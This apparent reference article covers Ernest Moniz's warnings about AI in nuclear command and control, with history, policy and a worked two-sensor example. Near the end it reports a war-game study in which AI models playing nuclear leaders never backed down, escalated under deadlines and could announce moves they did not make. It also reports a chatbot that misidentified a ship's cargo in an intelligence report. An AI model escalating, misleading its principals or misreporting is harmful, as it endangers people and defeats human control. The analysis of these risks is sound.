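# Ernest Moniz on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

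## Moniz and the danger of false nuclear warnings before 2023

Ernest Moniz is an American nuclear physicist and former US Secretary of Energy. Since 2023, he has warned about artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1973 and, according to MIT Physics' biography *Ernest J. Moniz*, worked on the theory of how electrons and mesons interact with atomic nuclei. From 1997 to 2001 he was an under secretary at the Department of Energy, which builds and maintains US warheads. He ran the department from 2013 to January 2017 and helped negotiate the nuclear agreement with Iran during that time. In June 2017 he became chief executive and co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risk. Former senator Sam Nunn and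 media owner Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, succeeded Moniz as chief executive on 17 November 2025, and NTI (2025) announced that he would stay on as co-chair.

For years before he spoke about AI, Moniz described the danger that a leader with minutes to decide might launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack that was not happening. He later added AI to that argument as another way a warning could go wrong.

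### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions from US doctrine: managing the forces, planning for their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. In 2021, the US system was more than 30 years old and had more than 200 component systems, according to *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for NTI.

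Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after it leaves the ground. In the United States, this sets off an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, where military analysts look for the same missile on ground-based radar and check the calculation of its path and likely target. They pass the warning to military and political leaders only if they believe the threat is real. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes straight to the leadership, while a human operator reports on a separate channel and can argue for blocking the alert as a mistake.

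In the United States, the next stage is an emergency conference, by telephone if necessary, in which senior officers brief the president on the attack and the prepared options for responding. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the order needs no one else's consent. The president uses a code to prove his or her identity when giving the order. A command center then sends a short encrypted message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who authenticate it before they launch.

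An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 15 minutes or less. Detection, assessment, the conference and the transmission of the order use up part of that time. Hruby and Miller estimate that this leaves a "decision time" of about 15 minutes in an ICBM attack. A submarine attack would leave much less.

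The deadline applies only to a state that wants to be able to fire before the incoming missiles land, which strategists call launch on warning or launch under attack. The case for it is that missiles in silos are easy targets and a leader who waits may lose them. A leader with submarines hidden at sea could wait and still retaliate. Hruby and Miller mention a similar proposal from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president would decide during the missiles' flight what should happen if he or she were killed, and the forces would not act until hours after confirmed nuclear explosions.

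The main technical protection against error is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor. A satellite measures infrared light from a hot engine, and a radar measures radio waves that bounce off a solid object. Something that causes a false reading in one, such as a forest fire or a detector fault, is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other at the same moment and place. Confirmation takes time, because radar on the ground cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The second reading comes minutes after the first, and later still for hypersonic gliders, which fly lower than ballistic missiles and can maneuver.

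### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet attack under way. Officers convened a threat conference. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected a missile. Within about six minutes, NORAD had concluded that the alarm was false. The screens had shown a simulated attack because test data had got into the computers that ran the live warning system. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility.

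The sensors had worked correctly. The error arose in the computers that combine the sensors' data into a picture for commanders. Having two kinds of sensor helped only because people checked the original readings instead of relying on that picture.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from faulty satellite readings. Shortly after midnight, in a bunker south of Moscow, the computers of a new warning system called Oko signaled the launch of one US missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to assess the warning for his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Ground radar could not yet help him because real missiles would still have been below its horizon. Some minutes later, radar had still detected no missiles,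 which supported his judgment. Oko's satellites viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle, and that night the Sun, the clouds and a satellite had lined up so that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered as launches.

Petrov therefore judged the alarm false before dual phenomenology could confirm or rule out an attack, relying on what he knew about war plans and the warning system. Another officer might have reported the same data as a real attack. It is hard to say how close this came to a Soviet launch, because Petrov's superiors, and then the country's leaders, would also have had to believe the report.

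### A false warning on purpose

Both alarms were accidents, but Moniz worried that somebody might cause one deliberately. In *Ernest Moniz*, a March 2019 Axios interview, he put the risk of nuclear use higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and described how it might happen. In the reporter's paraphrase, a state or some other group launches a cyberattack on command and control systems that leads to a false warning of incoming missiles. Communication between Washington and Moscow is so poor that the president has only minutes, and little information, to decide whether to respond.

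That autumn, Moniz and Nunn discussed the danger in a broader context in *Foreign Affairs*. According to NTI's summary, *The Return of Doomsday* (2019), eroding arms control, too little dialogue, new military technology and cyberthreats had left the United States and Russia in a state where a mishap could start a catastrophic chain of events. The proposed remedies were mostly diplomatic: renewed talks on crisis management, an extension of the New START treaty on long-range weapons, and more openness about missile defense, cyber and space.

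The cyberattack scenario requires several things to go wrong together. An intruder has to reach systems that their owners guard closely and often keep off outside networks. The false data then have to pass the analysts' checks, either by imitating a satellite and a radar at once or by entering after the two data streams have merged. Finally, the leader has to choose to fire before any warhead lands. The 1979 alarm makes the second step believable, since simulated missiles did appear on real screens, but the checks caught the error within minutes. Moniz did not estimate how likely the whole sequence was. His argument rests on the size of the loss, since even an improbable sequence deserves expensive precautions if it would end in a nuclear exchange.

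In November 2021, Moniz and Nunn proposed a specific precaution in *Biden should do more to prevent the accidental launch of nuclear weapons*, an opinion article in the *Washington Post* (Moniz and Nunn, 2021). They wrote that nine countries held more than 13,000 nuclear weapons and that in most of those countries one person could decide to launch them. They cited close calls "involving false alarms and faulty computers" and warned that a leader might use nuclear weapons in a crisis because of a false warning. They also warned that hostile states or other groups could disrupt command and early-warning systems with cyberattacks.

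Moniz and Nunn asked President Biden to order a "fail-safe" review, an internal examination of the safeguards against unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use, and to challenge the other nuclear powers to examine their own. They modeled the proposal on a review conducted under President George H. W. Bush from about 1990 to 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney initiated that review, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. Moniz and Nunn called it perhaps the most comprehensive review of US nuclear command and control, but they considered it out of date because threats from cyberspace, space and information warfare had grown since the Cold War, while many of the safeguards still dated from that era.

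The new review would have had many options to consider. Officials might certify the safety, security and reliability of nuclear systems at least every two years. Engineers might fit missiles with a means of destroying them after a mistaken launch, which deployed US weapons had never had. Washington could also work with other governments toward a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear systems, a joint center for sharing early-warning data, and ways of giving leaders more time to decide. Sharing data is most relevant to the 2019 scenario, because it would give a president who saw missiles on a screen some evidence from outside the possibly faulty system. However, it would require the two sides to cooperate when they trusted each other least. Congress later ordered a US review.

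The article observes that US nuclear systems would rely more and more on "digital and automated technologies". It does not name AI.

### NTI's first detailed study of AI in NC3

NTI's staff and fellows had already taken up that subject. The paper by Jill Hruby and Nina Miller came out in August 2021, three months before the *Washington Post* article. Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Miller was a doctoral student at MIT and a former NTI intern. The analysis is their own, though they thanked Moniz for encouraging them to evaluate benefits as well as risks.

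By AI they meant both rules-based programs, which follow if-then instructions that people write, and machine learning, which infers patterns from data. They acknowledged that most of the uses they discussed were hypothetical, and their ratings of benefit and risk are expert judgments, with no trials behind them. How hypothetical the subject was depends on how AI is defined. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count as AI the rules-based software that identifies missile launches in sensor data, and by that definition AI has long been part of early warning. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in the same month, September 2025, that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly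 into its NC3 systems, though some of this disagreement surely comes from different definitions of AI.

Hruby and Miller saw the least risk in using AI for communications. Software could detect intruders in the network and reroute messages when links fail, and a state whose links recover quickly has less reason to escalate after an attack on them. But they also found that AI creates a new vulnerability, because an intruder could corrupt the algorithm or its input data.

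Early warning was harder to judge. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, predict where a hypersonic glider is heading, and spot a failing sensor. Any minutes saved would give the leader more time to decide. But real attacks and real failures of warning systems are rare, so developers would have to train the software partly on simulated data, and it can fail badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. A simulation might leave out something like the reflection that set off the 1983 alarm. Hruby and Miller added that a human supervisor might not notice the error or be able to work out an independent answer in the time available.

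They also described a way to gain time that weakens the old safeguard. If satellite images had already shown preparations at a launch site, the system could warn leaders on the first infrared signal, before radar confirmed it, and correct the warning later if no missile appeared. Leaders would get the most time possible, but for part of it they would be considering an attack that only one kind of sensor had registered. The ability to observe launch preparations could also lead China and North Korea, which depend on mobile missiles that are hard to find, to adopt a policy of firing first or on warning if they feared losing those missiles.

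Hruby and Miller were fairly hopeful about decision-support software, which sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. Such software might establish that no massive attack was under way while panic spread on social media, or work out how each response could escalate a conflict. But they warned that a mistaken analysis could pass from the tools of conventional forces up into the nuclear system, or that software could treat unrelated events as parts of one attack. Leaders and staff would need training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

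Hruby and Miller rejected automated retaliation. The Soviet Union deployed a partial version, Perimeter, in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, launch authority passed to duty officers in a bunker. Two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had argued that the United States needed an AI system with predetermined responses because attacks were becoming too fast for a president to answer. Hruby and Miller granted that guaranteed retaliation might deter an attacker, but replied that weapons meant mainly for deterrence gain little from fighting at machine speed, and that an error in such a system could cause a nuclear attack. They cited a risk researcher's suggestion that Perimeter might mistake a meteorite strike for American warheads.

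In their view, keeping a human in the loop, so that a person and not a machine decides whether to use nuclear weapons, was necessary but not sufficient. People sometimes reject a machine's correct answers, and with experience they tend to trust it even when it is wrong. The rule was also under pressure, at least at the warning stage. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that to speed up missile detection, a human should supervise the machine's work without having to approve each step.

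In the paper, Hruby and Miller first recommended that the United States research how to test AI for uses where failure is catastrophic, design systems that fail safely, and publish the results where security allowed, so that rivals could avoid the same mistakes. They said nuclear-armed states should declare that they would not build fully autonomous nuclear weapons, that humans would always authorize nuclear use, and that their decision-support software would always include non-nuclear options. They also wanted AI on the agenda of talks among these states, and suggested starting with less sensitive work, such as common technical standards for testing.

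## 2023 and 2024: AI enters the case for fail-safe reviews

Congress ordered a US fail-safe review in December 2021, about six weeks after Moniz and Nunn called for one in the *Washington Post*. They had been pressing the government for a review since early 2020, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*. Moniz recalled in Physics Today's interview *Ernest Moniz on the nuclear weapons threat* (2024) that they "went directly to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees", whose chairs put the requirement into the defense authorization act for 2022.

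The act told the Secretary of Defense to provide for an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of US nuclear systems, modeled on the Kirkpatrick review (quoted in Andreasen 2024, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). Congress's stated reason was that new threats had arisen in the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains" (quoted in Berghofer 2025, *Guarding the unthinkable*). Moniz and Nunn had used almost the same list in their article, and it did not include AI.

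The Biden administration committed to the fail-safe review on 27 October 2022 in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy. It said the fail-safe review would cover the weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. NTI wanted scientists and private companies to contribute alongside government experts, and it wanted recommendations on policy and procedure as well as equipment. NTI's fact sheet gave "cyber" as the example of a modern technology that was bringing new risks to nuclear systems.

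### From cyberattack to AI

In February 2023 Moniz signed *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"*, a statement by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG). He convenes the group, a network of former officials and experts, with the former British defence secretary Des Browne, the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger, the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov and Nunn. All five conveners and 34 others signed the statement. It warned that a leader might decide to use nuclear weapons in a crisis because of "faulty judgment, false warnings of attack, or other miscalculation", and that adversaries, including non-state groups, might use cyberattacks to disrupt command and early-warning systems.

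The signatories asked every nuclear-armed state to examine its own safeguards. In the statement, which does not mention AI, they also suggested understandings between governments to rule out cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, command systems and early warning systems.

Two months later, Moniz and Nunn made the same case in *Foreign Affairs*. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of *Confronting the New Nuclear Peril*, they held up the US review as an example and argued that the dangers that prompted it almost certainly existed in other countries too. A state can review its own safeguards without a treaty or a negotiating partner, so the war in Ukraine was no reason to delay. The summary does not mention AI, but the full article might.

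The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's next statement, *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (February 2024), did mention AI. Moniz was again a convener, and Ivanov no longer was. The statement sets out seven principles for relations between Russia and the West, most of them about diplomacy. The signatories listed AI among the disruptive technologies that governments have a common interest in managing. They also wrote that AI, cyber and hypersonic capabilities "can dangerously compress decision time" and make it harder to manage very destructive weapons safely. Another principle is to give leaders more time to decide.

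Moniz had now signed a statement linking AI to shorter decision time, but the signatories did not explain how AI would shorten it. Hypersonic gliders do so because radar detects them late. Hruby and Miller had thought AI might save minutes in early warning, but it could still leave leaders with less time if each side's faster planning and targeting made the other afraid to wait. The statement also does not mention fail-safe reviews, so it does not present AI as a subject for them.

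Moniz himself cited AI as a reason for fail-safe reviews in a spring 2024 interview, which Physics Today published in June. He defined fail-safe to mean that a failure of command-and-control systems "does not lead to catastrophe". He said that US and Russian presidents had received false information about incoming strikes, and that the only systematic US review was more than 30 years old. He knew of no such review in any other country. Because of cyberattacks and newer technologies, including AI, he thought that "everything should be on the table for evaluation".

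AI was a small part of the danger Moniz described, and he did not name any AI system or distinguish early warning from decision support. He thought the risk of nuclear use was probably at least as high as in the Cuban missile crisis, and he began with Vladimir Putin's threats over Ukraine, China's growing arsenal and North Korea before turning to cybersecurity and AI. Asked whether accidental use was still his biggest concern, he said it would have been 20 years earlier, but deliberate use by a nuclear-armed state had since become a serious worry again.

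Andreasen, a consultant to NTI and a former White House defense official, gave AI more prominence in September 2024. He wrote that new technologies, including cyber and AI, were increasing the risk of nuclear blunders and that fail-safe measures in every nuclear-armed state were the best remedy. His suggested safeguards included a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, limits on the president's sole authority to order their use, and a means of destroying a missile after a mistaken launch.

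None of these measures deals with AI directly. That is partly a strength, because a way to destroy a missile in flight is useful whether the mistake began with a hacker, a faulty chip or a machine-learning model. But a government cannot use them to judge whether a particular model is reliable enough for early warning. Reviewers would need the kind of testing methods that Hruby and Miller had asked the United States to develop.

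The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) took the argument to Beijing in October 2024, where former US and Asian officials met current and former Chinese officials and experts. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), participants agreed that reviews had become more urgent because most nuclear-armed states were modernizing their forces while cyberthreats and AI were developing. Together, these trends could leave leaders with even less time.

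The participants had trouble translating the term into Chinese. They considered several versions, including "preventing nuclear mismanagement", "safeguarding unintentional nuclear use" and "loss of control". The choice affects what a review would cover. A leader who orders a launch because of a false warning has not lost control of the weapons, so a Chinese review of "loss of control" might overlook the error that worries Moniz most.

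### A finished review with no public findings

The US review was almost complete by then. NTI says the law required an independent advisory committee. Berghofer, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, which campaigns with NTI for these reviews, writes that semi-independent outsiders conducted the review. They had access to classified information but did not belong to the organizations that build and operate the weapons. NTI's published accounts do not name them.

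The EASLG wrote in February 2023 that the review had recently begun, and Moniz expected it to finish in the fall of 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that it ended that year and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer also puts its completion shortly before the Trump administration took office in January 2025, but in October 2025 she assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results. NTI's account is probably more reliable, since NTI had worked with Congress on the mandate and reports the briefing as fact, while Berghofer was making an inference. The briefing may also have taken place after she wrote.

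When Berghofer wrote, the Trump administration had not publicly discussed the findings or any plan to act on them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers examined AI, although Moniz had said that they should. In October 2025, after Moniz and Nunn had led a delegation to China, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing* (2025) described both US reviews as successful, but there is no public evidence to show whether the recent one was.

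Evidence may come later. Berghofer found few public references to the Kirkpatrick review, but she credits it with at least one physical change. In the late 1990s, several years after the review ended, the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

### Schmidt on time and human control

Moniz hosted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, at the first NTI Innovation Forum, which was devoted to AI. Patricia Jaworek, of NTI's nuclear policy staff, wrote an undated account of the forum in which she listed President Biden's executive order on AI among "recent starting points" for regulation. Parke (2023) wrote in November that the order had been issued in the preceding weeks, so Jaworek was writing in late 2023 at the earliest, and the forum probably took place that winter.

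She quotes only Schmidt. He was not very worried about AI in existing nuclear systems, because they still relied on old technology such as floppy disks, which is harder to hack. He expected modernization to remove that protection. He wanted humans to keep the final decision over nuclear weapons, drones and other autonomous weapons, but he doubted this would be enough in a fast-moving crisis: "Compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk." He added that AI systems were powerful but made mistakes.

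His point is that a person can have the formal power to decide but too little time to use it. A president with 15 minutes and one machine-made assessment may be able to do little more than accept or reject it. Moniz's worry about decision time supports the same conclusion, though Jaworek does not report Moniz's reply.

Schmidt also expected AI to help both attackers and defenders in a cyberattack. An attacker could have it search for weaknesses and keep trying until it got in. Defenders would need their own AI to recognize the pattern, and a way to disconnect completely from the internet. He proposed that governments start with a "no-surprise" treaty, under which they would not test new systems in secret, because a rival that detected a secret test might react.

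### What governments promised

Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body that in 2021 recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that in mid-2021 he suggested the United States declare it would not use AI to make nuclear decisions. He recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would want to use AI that way. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because the officials had more important concerns.

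In the same document that announced the fail-safe review, the US administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warning and advice that a president receives. But the promise does not define which actions are critical, and it allows AI to produce the warning as long as a person takes part. McGuire rejects the idea that it keeps AI out of NC3. He thinks AI has to be used throughout the system and will be very useful in early warning, while the decision to launch stays with the president.

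Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later in 2022. In November 2024, after about two years of US efforts, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that this statement was much simpler than the American one. He would not call it an agreement, but he counted it as a win by the standards of US–Chinese arms control because each government had put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. McGuire added that China seldom says anything about nuclear policy.

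The shared sentence covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. China could use AI to detect missiles, or to recommend a response to them, without breaking its commitment. Each side would also find it hard to check the other's compliance because, as Vaddi pointed out, militaries keep their use of AI secret.

Congress added its own statement on 23 December 2024, in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Chapter 24—Nuclear Posture*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways AI might do so: by affecting how weapons work, how crews validate messages from their commanders, or the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

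All three concern the weapons themselves or what happens after the president has decided. The section would cover a forged launch order, but not a false warning that persuaded a president to give a real one. On this point it is narrower than the administration's 2022 promise, which at least mentioned informing decisions. As a statement of policy, the section also sets no test that an AI system would have to pass.

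### Cotton's plans for decision support

Meanwhile, the US military was planning uses of AI that the US–Chinese statement and section 1638 left open. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes two talks by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. In October 2024 he said the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that used AI to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short. He said AI would process large amounts of data and inform decisions but must never make them.

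The following month he said, as an example, that he would like to give a president options for a requested military action in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to sort intelligence and surveillance data and track the condition of his forces. He assured his audience that Strategic Command would never have anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war.

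Cotton's example concerns a president who wants a new plan. In a missile attack, officers would brief options they had prepared long before, so faster planning would save little of the 15 minutes. Saving more time would require quicker detection and assessment, where an error could mislead the president. Cotton's quoted remarks do not cover how his command would test the tools or what staff should do if they doubted an answer.

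Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command in charge of bombers and land-based missiles, came closer to addressing that problem in 2025. He wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a launch order through a damaged or compromised network. But he said AI was "only as good as the data that is fed into it", and that if the data were corrupt, nobody could tell whether the output was right. He concluded that a human must stay in the loop to check the data. In a crisis, that person would need a source of information that the corruption had not reached. NORAD officers had such a source in 1979, when they called the radar and satellite sites directly.

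## February 2025: the warning that a leader could be misled

In February 2025, around the time of the Munich Security Conference, Damien McElroy of *The National*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, interviewed Moniz. *Moniz speaks with The National on AI's Potential Use in Nuclear Weapons*, a notice from the EFI Foundation, the energy policy group he founded and leads, describes the subject as his concern about the use of AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. The interview is his fullest known public statement on AI and launch decisions. He may have gone further in a 2026 podcast, since the foundation's *Moniz on DSR Network's AI, Energy, and Climate Podcast* lists AI and nuclear security among the podcast's topics.

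The strongest claim in McElroy's article, that assurances about keeping a human in the loop are becoming obsolete, is the reporter's paraphrase of Moniz, not a quotation. It could mean that governments will stop requiring a human in the loop, or that the requirement will protect nobody once all of the human's information comes from a machine. The second reading is more likely, because in his other statements Moniz kept returning to leaders who act on false data.

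Moniz described that problem in *Former Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz*, an undated episode of Lynn Thoman's podcast. He mentioned that the United States had just completed its fail-safe review, so he was probably speaking in late 2024 or early 2025. He said that once a missile attack is identified, the president has perhaps 10 minutes to decide "whether the data are correct or not". He listed cyber issues, 3D printing, drones and robotics as new challenges to nuclear command and control.

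When Thoman asked what good the new technologies might do, Moniz chose AI. It can search huge amounts of data for very small signals, and NTI had used machine learning to find five or six organizations in one country with suspicious trade patterns that nobody had previously identified. His example concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, not missile warning, but much of an early-warning analyst's job is also to pick out faint signals.

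NTI announced that Moniz, Browne and Ischinger would release a new statement from the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) at a lunch in Munich on 15 February. The group's *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) said that cyberthreats and AI "have compounded the risk of nuclear conflagration" while dialogue and arms control had become harder. It concluded that every nuclear-armed state should urgently carry out a fail-safe review. A year earlier, the group had linked AI to shorter decision time but had not mentioned these reviews. It now gave AI as a reason for them, as Moniz had done in *Physics Today*.

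The signatories also asked the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to commit publicly to fail-safe before the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They named AI again as one of the technologies that threaten the rules for peaceful use of space. They did not explain how AI adds to the nuclear risk in either case. In space, one possibility is an attack on warning satellites, which would leave commanders with only radar.

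### Testing the argument

Put together, Moniz's remarks amount to an argument with three premises:

- A leader has only minutes to decide after a credible warning.
- Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening.
- AI can corrupt or distort the information that reaches the leader.

If all three are true, a human being can keep full authority over nuclear weapons and still use them by mistake.

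Moniz's estimate of 10 minutes is shorter than the 15 that Hruby and Miller gave. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, put the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He thought hypersonic gliders could cut it to less than 10. But the deadline applies only to states that want to be able to launch on warning, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that giving up missiles in silos would reduce the risk from a false warning. The premise of a short deadline therefore holds for the United States and Russia as they are now armed.

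The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened more than 40 years ago. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that nuclear-armed states had since worked hard to avoid depending on one person who refuses to turn a key. He thought the old kinds of false alarm were much less likely now, though not impossible. Outsiders can do little to check this, because governments keep most records of their warning systems secret.

AI has reportedly misled the US military, though not in nuclear command. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (nuclear-news, 2026), CNN's Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen described a case from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. A US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. According to the journalists' unnamed sources, armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military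 aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst at a special operations command had compiled it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

People were in the loop at every stage of that episode. The analyst circulated the report and commanders planned the operation, and for a while none of them caught the error. Someone eventually caught it because there was time to go back to the source, which a president with 10 minutes might not have.

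Lin argued that AI would have made the 1979 alarm worse. A realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that combined those data would "almost certainly" have reported a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have recognized the false alarm. This argument holds if the AI received only the combined data, because it would then have had no way to identify the error. But the radar and satellite sites had detected nothing in 1979, and software with a direct link to them might have found the mismatch faster than the officers who telephoned the sites.

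Lin also imagined a command chain in which the leader is the only person. Software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the threat and sends the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is technically still in the loop, but knows only what the software has provided.

### A worked example with two sensors

The numbers in this example are an invented illustration. They do not come from Moniz or from any real warning system.

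If a sensor registers 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as fires, rocket tests and sunlight on clouds, and mistakes 1 in 10,000 of them for an attack, it will raise one false alarm a year on average. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the sensor would never miss one, then in 1,000 years there would be about 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm. Any given alarm would therefore have about a 0.1% chance of being real.

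Dual phenomenology makes warnings more reliable by adding a different kind of sensor. If the second sensor has the same error rate as the first and its errors are independent, both would misread the same event about once in 10,000 years. There would be about ten real attacks in that time, so when both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is ten in eleven, or about 91%.

Finally, suppose a single AI system interprets both sensors, and half of the mistakes it makes on one sensor also occur on the other. It would then produce a false double alarm every two years. The president would still hear that two sensors agreed, but the chance that a double alarm was real would fall to about 0.2%.

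| How the alarm arises | False alarms expected per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.0001 | 91% |
| One AI reads both and repeats 1 error in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 48% |
| One AI reads both and repeats half its errors | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Repeating half its errors is a harsh assumption, but even if the AI repeated only one in 1,000, the figure would fall to about 48%. If it made a tenth as many errors but still repeated half of them, the figure would rise to only about 2%. To restore the original 91% while still repeating half, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 50 million.

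Real officers have evidence that this calculation leaves out. Petrov, for instance, doubted that a war would begin with only five missiles. But in a crisis, an attack is more likely and a false alarm is harder to dismiss. Engineers could avoid much of the problem by building and training separate software for each sensor and by letting analysts see the raw readings.

### Experiments on people and on AI models

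Raw readings help only if people are willing to disbelieve the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested this willingness in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

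This is mildly encouraging for NC3 because it suggests that training can help, although the researchers could not prove that training caused the difference. But the cadets were students who answered a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete it. None of them was a tired duty officer facing a real alarm, and a president may have had no comparable training.

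Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This finding is more worrying for early warning, because a good warning system might be right for years, and its operators would have learned to trust it by the day it failed. Distrusting a correct system can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

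Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied what AI models do when they have to make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

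No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Payne found that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models, but that strategic nuclear attacks were rare. AI Frontiers cites a widely reported figure from the study, that the models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. That figure must include lesser steps, since strategic attacks were rare.

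Deadlines greatly changed the outcomes. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. If that behavior carried over to decision-support software, its advice might be most aggressive when a leader had the least time to question it.

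There are good reasons not to apply Payne's results directly to AI that advises leaders. The models played leaders in a game rather than advising a person who could refuse. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the game's accidents could only escalate a crisis and occurred only after the game had reached the nuclear threshold. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi observed that the result of a war game depends on what its designers want to test, and McGuire thought that AI's readiness to use nuclear weapons in such games could change as models improve. Payne's experiment is a reason to test any software that proposes military options, but it has little bearing on software that identifies missiles.

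### Objections and replies

McGuire expects AI to improve early warning and is not convinced that AI-made misinformation is a special danger there. He told ChinaTalk that AI can also detect misinformation, as chatbots on social media already do with many false posts. Vaddi added that faster detection might give a president more time to make a prudent decision. He thought experts had perhaps focused too much on the danger of adversaries planting false data in nuclear systems, given how limited AI's role in those systems still was.

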